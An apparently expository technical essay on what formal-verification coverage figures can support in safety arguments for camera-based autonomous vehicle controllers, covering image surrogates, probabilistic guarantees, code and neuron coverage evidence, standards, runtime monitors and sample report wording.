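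Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies each of 7,056 pixel values by either 0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results to get a steering command. A fog model gets every pixel wrong by 0.01. If the signs of the errors are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically move the steering by 0.00084, or 7% of the 0.0120 tolerance from the steering study. If each error has the same sign as its pixel's multiplier, errors of the same size add up to 0.071, almost six times the tolerance.

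Geng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained decoders in two ways. One version learned only to reproduce images, with extra weight on the pixels that affect the controller most. The other also learned to produce images that make the controller issue the same command as the originals. They tested both on the braking system and on mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill.

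| System | Surrogate | Squared pixel error | Command error | Trajectory gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | GAN | 0.0254 | 0.1226 | 5.26% |
| Braking | Decoder, images only | 0.0077 | 0.0259 | 5.28% |
| Braking | Decoder, images and commands | 0.0080 | 0.0254 | 4.45% |
| Mountain car | GAN | 0.0480 | 0.3109 | 3.52% |
| Mountain car | Decoder, images only | 0.0023 | 0.2483 | 3.05% |
| Mountain car | Decoder, images and commands | 0.0029 | 0.0184 | 0.07% |

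The trajectory gap is the average difference between the states reached with simulator images and with generated ones, as a share of each variable's range. On mountain car, the decoder with the lower pixel error had a command error more than 13 times as large as the other decoder's. For braking, both decoders had about a fifth of the GAN's command error, but the trajectory gap hardly changed. The difference between 4.45% and 5.26% is smaller than the spread between individual drives.

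Visual similarity is therefore a poor test of a surrogate. A better test is whether the network gives the same commands for generated and real images. The measured difference in commands, 0.0254, is an average, so the commands must differ by more for some images. If 0.0254 were the maximum, a verifier could allow for it, for example by widening a computed brake range of 0.2 to 0.3 to about 0.175 to 0.325.

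Training on commands also ties the surrogate to one controller. When Geng and colleagues weighted commands very heavily, the squared pixel error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original value, and they note that the decoder then fits the controller rather than the camera. A retrained controller may rely on different pixels, so the developer would have to check the surrogate again. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their decoder to images alone, but that doesn't make the controller's commands on generated images match its commands on real ones.

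The fog experiment also gives a reason to doubt results from the simulator, whose fog is another model. If a network can react very differently to two kinds of fog that look alike, its behaviour in simulated fog is weak evidence of how it would behave in real fog.

### Allowing for the surrogate's error

One proposed repair is to put a norm ball around every generated image. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that every real image is within a distance ε of some generated image of the same state:

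max over s and ξ of [min over z of ‖h(s, ξ) − g(s, z)‖] ≤ ε.

If every image the camera can take is within ε of some generated image, then a proof that covers the balls of radius ε around all the generated images also holds for the real system.

The theorem is sound, but its usefulness depends on ε, which Ma and colleagues don't measure. The colour braking decoder has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on the test images, so at least one pixel must be wrong by that much or more. Unless a different sun height gives a closer match, an L∞ radius would have to be at least that large, and probably much larger. Bounds over such large balls would usually be too loose to prove anything.

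A finite sample can't establish a maximum over all conditions either. If a developer checks 3,000 independent images and all are within ε, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of images from the same conditions are further away. But a braking drive of 238 steps uses 238 images, so the chance that at least one is outside its ball could be as high as 24%.

Ma and colleagues also replace the grid of starting states with a random sample. They draw N states, run the verifier from each one over all values of the latent variables, and count the number V with a successful proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of starting states from which the system is safe is at least

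V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The guarantee is semi-probabilistic because it covers every image in the modelled set but only a share of starting states. The experiments use 2,000 states. At 95% confidence, the formula subtracts 3 percentage points from the share of proofs that succeed, so 1,900 successful proofs would guarantee safety from at least 92% of starting states. The formula is conservative when nearly every proof succeeds. If all 2,000 succeeded, it would guarantee 97%, while an exact calculation would guarantee 99.85%.

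Sampling avoids the heavy computation a grid requires, because the number of states needed doesn't grow with the number of scenario parameters. But the developer doesn't learn where the remaining unsafe states are, and they might all be at high speed in low sun. The result also holds only for a fixed number of steps and for states drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

Ma and colleagues' experiments included a physical one-tenth-scale racing car that follows lanes in a miniature city. They further trained an image generator, first trained on simulated driving, on 400 photographs from the miniature city that they had labelled by hand. This brings the generator closer to a real camera than simulator images alone could. But it produces greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and 400 photographs can't show that it reproduces everything the camera might record.

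### Testing whether a new environment fits the model

Another repair is to model the errors a vision system makes when it estimates the vehicle's state, without generating images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They divide the possible states into tiles and record how often each size of error occurs in each tile, which gives a range for each error's probability. A program then finds the probabilities within those ranges that are worst for safety, and these give a lower limit on the chance that the vehicle succeeds.

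When the vehicle moves to a new environment, the developer collects new data and calculates how likely the new error probabilities are to fall within the old ranges. If they probably do, the original guarantee probably still holds. The final claim therefore combines a confidence level with a minimum success rate, such as "we are 90% confident that the vehicle succeeds at least 95% of the time".

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle heading for a target whose position it can only estimate. In four environments like the original, the conformance score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large added bias in the estimates, the score was 0.0000 every time, and the vehicle's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller biases because they couldn't clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. A developer would need the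 most help with these smaller biases, since a large one is obvious from the driving.

The scores are also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem requires the whole model to fit, but the reported score is the median over all tiles, because tiles with little data give unreliably low values. A median of 0.78 means that half the tiles have at least a 0.78 probability of fitting. If all 576 tiles had that probability independently, the chance that they all fit would be about 10^-62. The score can flag large changes, but it isn't the confidence level in the guarantee.

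The other test was mountain car with noise added to the images, so neither test involved road driving. The method doesn't need a realistic image generator, which is an advantage for a road vehicle, but it does need enough data from every tile in the new environment and the vehicle's true state for each image.

### Why failures can transfer when proofs do not

Akinwande and colleagues argue for using world models, learned models that predict what a system will observe, on the grounds that failures found in them have transferred to real systems. They cite Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) for this, but *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* describes a different kind of experiment.

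Ward and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of successful runs in which a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot to handle cables in a data centre. The model estimates its own uncertainty, and they used high uncertainty as a failure alarm. Across 16 test recordings, the alarm separated successes from failures with an average accuracy of 92.0%. The failures, mostly dropped cables, happened on the real robot. The team did not find failures in the model and then reproduce them on the robot.

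An alarm like this could still help a car detect images unlike those its surrogate was trained on, to which a proof may not apply. But it also flagged about 12% of the successful recordings, which would mean many false alarms on the road.

Proofs about a surrogate might not transfer to the road even if every failure found in the surrogate recurred there. A single test can confirm a failure. If the car crashes in low sun in the surrogate, the developer can recreate the situation on a test track and see whether it crashes there too. A proof covers every image in a set, so it fails to transfer if the camera produces even one harmful image outside that set.

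For example, suppose a car fails in eight kinds of lighting and the surrogate can reproduce only three of them. A search of the surrogate finds three failures, and all three recur on the road. After the developer fixes them, the verifier proves the car safe in every image the surrogate can produce, but the car still fails in the other five kinds of lighting.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *WorldFailBench* that learned models miss failures. They tested seven world models of robots handling objects. They used a conventional simulator as the reference and looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes where a small difference, such as a slightly moved object, changed the robot's success rate. They then ran the same robot controller inside each world model. On two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate.

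The test concerns robot arms rather than cars, and Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where success was known to change, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary scenes. But a safety proof depends on these boundaries between success and failure. If a braking surrogate had the same fault, the verifier could correctly prove a cell safe for the generated images even though the real car would crash from some states in that cell.

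## What a coverage figure allows a safety argument to claim

Proofs for 95% of a domain don't show that a car is acceptably safe there, even if the camera surrogate omits nothing. That conclusion also needs other premises and depends on how much time the car spends in the part without proofs.

### From proved cells to a safe vehicle

Suppose a developer has divided the ODD into n cells. Let wᵢ be the share of driving time spent in cell i, and hᵢ the number of dangerous failures per hour there. The overall failure rate is

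h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

If a proof rules out dangerous failures in a cell, its hᵢ is zero. The sum then reduces to

h = W × r,

where W is the share of driving time spent in cells without a proof, and r is the average failure rate in those cells. The car is acceptably safe if h is below an agreed target. The percentage of cells with a proof doesn't appear in either formula.

The calculation rests on six premises.

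| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The network behaves correctly at the reference input | A certificate around a misread sign proves only that the network misreads it throughout the region |
| The developer knows how driving time is spread over the domain | The same certified squares can contain 70% of one fleet's driving and 2% of another's |
| The list of parameters is complete | A list of weather and road types leaves out street art that looks like a bus |
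| The image map is faithful | The camera can produce a harmful image that the surrogate can't |
| The network hasn't changed | Retraining with another random seed can move the certified share by tens of percentage points |
| The proved property rules out the harm | An average steering error within tolerance can hide a 16-second error that takes the car out of its lane |

The first premise matters for stability certificates, but a proof that the car stops before reaching an obstacle needs no reference input because it already concerns correct behaviour. For norm balls around recorded images, the covered fraction is close to zero, so W is practically 1. Those certificates leave the bound on the failure rate unchanged unless the car also checks each new image as it drives.

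If the parameter list omits a condition, the car can miss its safety target even with a proof for every cell. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the level that Peleska and colleagues used for driverless freight trains. If an unlisted condition comes up once in 100,000 hours and one encounter in ten ends in a dangerous failure, the car fails once per million hours, which is ten times the target rate. One way to look for gaps is to check separately, as de Gelder and colleagues do, whether the scenarios cover every relevant aspect of the ODD and whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data. The second check can reveal something that was left out of the ODD by mistake.

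Linking the proved property to the harm takes the most work. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, discuss an earlier safety-case template with two sample claims: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

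Their template starts with the probability that a perception error causes a crash and splits it by situation. For a car waiting to turn left, the crash rate depends on how often the car makes such turns, how often it overlooks an oncoming vehicle for long enough to pull out, and how often a crash follows. Suppose it makes two such turns an hour, overlooks the oncoming vehicle in one turn in 10 million, and crashes in half of those cases. Left turns alone would then cause one crash per 10 million hours, which would use up the whole target.

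A certificate can help only with the second of those three numbers. Its help there is limited because most certificates apply to a single frame, while the danger usually comes from errors over several frames in a row.

Salay and colleagues want every step of the argument to be deductive except the lowest, which rests on evidence such as test results. A certificate is also deductive, but W and any evidence that the surrogate matches the camera come from driving records, so the complete argument can't be more certain than those records.

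### When 5% of the cells hold 40% of the driving

Suppose the ODD has 10,000 cells and the verifier has proved 9,500 of them safe. Suppose also that the car spends 40% of its driving time in the other 500, perhaps because those cells have another vehicle a few metres ahead and the car's owners commute in heavy traffic.

To meet the target of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the failure rate in the 500 cells must be below one per 4 million hours. A failure-free test must last about three times the target interval to give 95% confidence, so the developer needs 12 million hours of driving in those cells without a dangerous failure. A thousand test cars, each driving ten hours a day only in those conditions, would take more than three years. If the 500 cells held only 5% of driving time, 1.5 million hours would be enough.

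Without the proofs, the developer would need 30 million failure-free hours across the whole ODD, 18 million of them in the 9,500 cells. The proofs replace those 18 million hours but none of the other 12 million, because a proof for one cell is not evidence about neighbouring cells.

Without testing, a coverage figure gives no information about the failure rate in the uncertified cells. These may include cells where a simulation has already ended in a collision, cells where the verifier ran out of time and cells it never tried. Coverage would be 95% whether the car never failed in the 500 uncertified cells or failed every time it entered one.

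The unproved part of the domain also tends to become more dangerous as coverage rises. Suppose ten cells in a hundred contain failures. When the verifier has proved 50 cells, 20% of the remaining cells contain failures, and when it has proved 90, all of them do. A failure rate measured in the unproved part early in a project therefore tends to be lower than the rate at the end.

The developer can also exclude the 500 cells from the ODD. Coverage then becomes 100%, but the car can't drive itself for 40% of its owners' driving time. It also needs a reliable way to detect when it is about to enter an excluded cell.

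### Whether code coverage and neuron coverage predict failures

Software developers have long used a different coverage figure, code coverage, as a sign of quality. It is the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests runs. A tool can measure it in minutes, whereas nobody knows how many faults remain in the program.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' tests, 1,000 at each size. They then made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small deliberate error, and measured how well a set finds faults by counting how many of these errors it detected.

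Larger test sets run more code and detect more errors, so coverage and detection were closely correlated when Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored size. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. It was lower among sets of equal size. For one program it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85, but for another it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal untested code, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are effective.

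Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. In it, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that coverage and size are so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. They also show that if nearly every test set detects a fault, no measure can correlate strongly with detecting it. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal a particular fault. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, and the highest possible correlation is then 0.56 instead of 1.

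The second objection has less force against the 2014 study, which measured the share of thousands of artificial errors that tests detected, rather than whether they detected a single fault. Chen and colleagues studied 231 real faults and found that test sets with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault, but these sets were also larger. Code coverage is therefore correlated with finding faults, and the dispute is over how much it adds to what the number of tests already predicts.

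The evidence is worse for neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate beyond a chosen threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built 2,095 sets of 100 altered images for eight networks, two of which steer a car from dashcam images. They used two standard attack algorithms with an added term that pushes more neurons past the threshold. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

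The added term may explain part of this result. As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased its weight, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, so the sets generated with the most weight on coverage also contained the weakest attacks. This is good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using neuron coverage to judge existing tests.

Later studies disagree about whether a better measure would help. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that surprise coverage correlates with the errors found, while measures based on neuron outputs do not. Surprise coverage depends on how much a network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to training data. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures, including two versions of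 surprise coverage, in 210 configurations and also found reason to doubt that such measures are reliable.

A developer who only wants to find failures may do better to select test images by the network's uncertainty than by coverage. Byun and colleagues selected the dashcam images that three steering networks were least certain about, and 56% to 78% of these exposed failures, compared with 16% to 17% of random images. When they also required each selected image to raise a coverage measure, the share that exposed failures fell for every measure they tried on those networks.

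### Why a proof differs from a test

A test in a cell can miss a fault in that cell. Stefani and colleagues cite a model from software reliability in which a test finds a fault only if the test runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Placing a test in a cell meets only the first condition. Test coverage is therefore an indirect sign of quality, and someone has to check whether it predicts failures.

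A proof doesn't depend on observing a fault. If the six premises hold, no dangerous failure can occur in a proved cell, so there is no correlation to establish there. But when the verifier settles another thousand cells, the developer knows more about the car without the car becoming any safer.

Certified coverage also avoids a problem with some measures of test coverage, which can fall when tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage should never fall when a test is added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They criticise a recent measure based on the variance of neuron outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Certified coverage meets all three requirements as long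 as the network, the domain and the way of measuring it stay the same, since another proof can never shrink the certified set.

A coverage figure could still be a poor guide to which of two networks fails less. The steering and braking studies allow a few comparisons, on a far smaller scale than 31,000 sets of tests. In the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, the car stayed in its lane in all five certified combinations of road, network and condition, but left it in five of the seven uncertified ones. In the braking study by Cai and colleagues, however, slower brake updates raised the proved share but made the car slightly less safe. The digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained with different seeds had almost the same accuracy but very different certified shares, so among those networks the certified share is a poor guide to ordinary errors.

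A study like the one on code coverage would train many driving networks, compute the proved share for each on the same cells, and count failures on drives not used in the proofs. It would also have to give the verifier the same time limit for every network, because some networks are easier to verify.

### What standards ask for

According to Inozemtseva and Holmes, the aviation standard DO-178B requires tests of the most critical aircraft software to achieve full modified condition/decision coverage, one of the strictest forms of code coverage in regular use. Their own results for a closely related form of coverage made them doubt that this requirement necessarily improves quality. The requirement is at least well defined, because a program contains a finite list of decisions, whereas an ODD has no such list until someone chooses the cells.

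The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning is less specific. Its provision DM-08 calls for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". According to Stefani and colleagues, the guidance suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes, then assessing the density of the data and the stability of the model. Collins Aerospace tried a check of this kind on two categorical parameters in a joint report with the agency, but did not specify the size of the boxes and judged the result by eye. Stefani and colleagues propose a pass mark of 100% of the relevant cells.

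DM-08 requires test data, so certificates alone wouldn't satisfy it. They could still support a claim that the model is stable within a box if the certified region fills the whole box, not just the areas around a few points.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries of coverage to other standards or expert judgment. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Salay and colleagues take their hazard analysis from this standard and ISO 26262, and use it to look for driving scenarios in which a particular behaviour of the car, combined with the reactions of others, leads to harm. In a safety argument based on this analysis, a proof is valuable if it rules out the dangerous behaviour in a named scenario, however small a share of the domain the scenario fills.

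### Claims that a coverage figure supports

The strongest claim a developer can make is that the car stops before contact from every state in the proved cells, for every image the surrogate can produce. No number of test drives could establish this. The claim is most useful when the cells form a region that people can describe, such as all speeds up to 15 m/s with at least 30 metres to the obstacle. Thousands of scattered cells may give the same percentage, but they are much less useful to the rest of the safety case.

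Coverage is also a fair way to compare verifiers if they work on the same network, property and cells, and the developer reports the computing time. The two sets of results for the greyscale braking problem allow such a comparison, and they show real progress in verification. Comparing networks takes more care. The evidence favours one network over another if it has proofs for all the cells that the other has and some more, with no additional failures. If each has proofs for cells that the other lacks, the developer has to weigh those cells by driving time.

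Verification also finds failures, which are worth knowing about at any level of coverage, even if the developer never publishes a figure.

A developer can use the cells without proofs to decide where to collect data next, and could rank them by driving time. In the example with 10,000 cells, an average unproved cell holds 0.08% of driving time and an average proved cell holds about 0.006%. Settling the busiest unproved cells first would reduce W fastest.

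Finally, the developer can restrict the car to the proved cells and use a monitor to enforce the restriction. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed a run-time monitor for a self-parking car. The monitor combines measurements such as light level, fog and speed with the uncertainty of the network and its data to compute a level of confidence that the car's obstacle detector is working safely.

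A decision tree trained on simulated drives set some of the ODD's limits, and the result shows why proofs would be useful here. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, the printed rules allow speeds only up to 43.79 km/h, but another rule allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy. The car would then be outside its ODD at 50 km/h and apparently inside it again at 60. An engineer would be unlikely to choose such a limit deliberately, and it probably reflects a shortage of simulated drives at some speeds. An attempted proof for all speeds from 57 km/h upwards would either justify the rule or fail.

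A monitor makes errors too, so the permitted region has to be smaller than the proved one. If the proofs hold from 20 metres outwards and the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, the car should treat any reading below 21 metres as outside the permitted region. The car also needs enough time to stop or hand over control before it crosses the edge.

Even an imperfect monitor can greatly reduce the testing that remains. Suppose the car no longer drives itself in the 500 unproved cells, except for the 1% of its time there that the monitor misses. About 0.4% of the original driving time is then left without a proof. If the car is allowed one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of original driving, it can have one per 40,000 missed hours, and demonstrating this would take 120,000 failure-free hours instead of 12 million. However, those test hours must come from moments the monitor misses,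 which may well be the most dangerous ones.

### Wording for a report

A developer could report the example with 10,000 cells like this:

> For network build 7, we proved that the car stops without contact from every state in 9,500 of 10,000 cells, for every image that camera model 3 can produce. In last year's fleet data, the car spent 60% of its driving time in these cells. We found collisions in another 120 cells, which accounted for 3% of driving time, and the car no longer drives itself there. The remaining 380 cells accounted for 37% of driving time and are unresolved. We drove 200,000 hours in them without a dangerous failure, which supports a dangerous failure rate below one per 66,000 hours there, with 95% confidence. The cells divide only distance and speed. Every proof assumes daylight, a dry road and a stationary vehicle ahead. We compared the camera model with 20,000 road images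 and list the differences in an appendix. The proofs no longer apply if the network, the camera or the image processing changes.

The unresolved cells now hold 37 of the remaining 97 percentage points of driving time, or about 38%. If the proofs hold on the road, the overall rate of dangerous failures is below one per 173,000 hours. A target of one per 10 million hours is almost 60 times stricter, and a reader could not work that out from the statement that 95% of the domain is verified.

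If a summary has room for only one number, the 60% of driving time is more informative than the 95% of cells. Dividing the same proved region into finer cells doesn't change the 60%, and the remaining 40% is the share of driving time that still needs other evidence.
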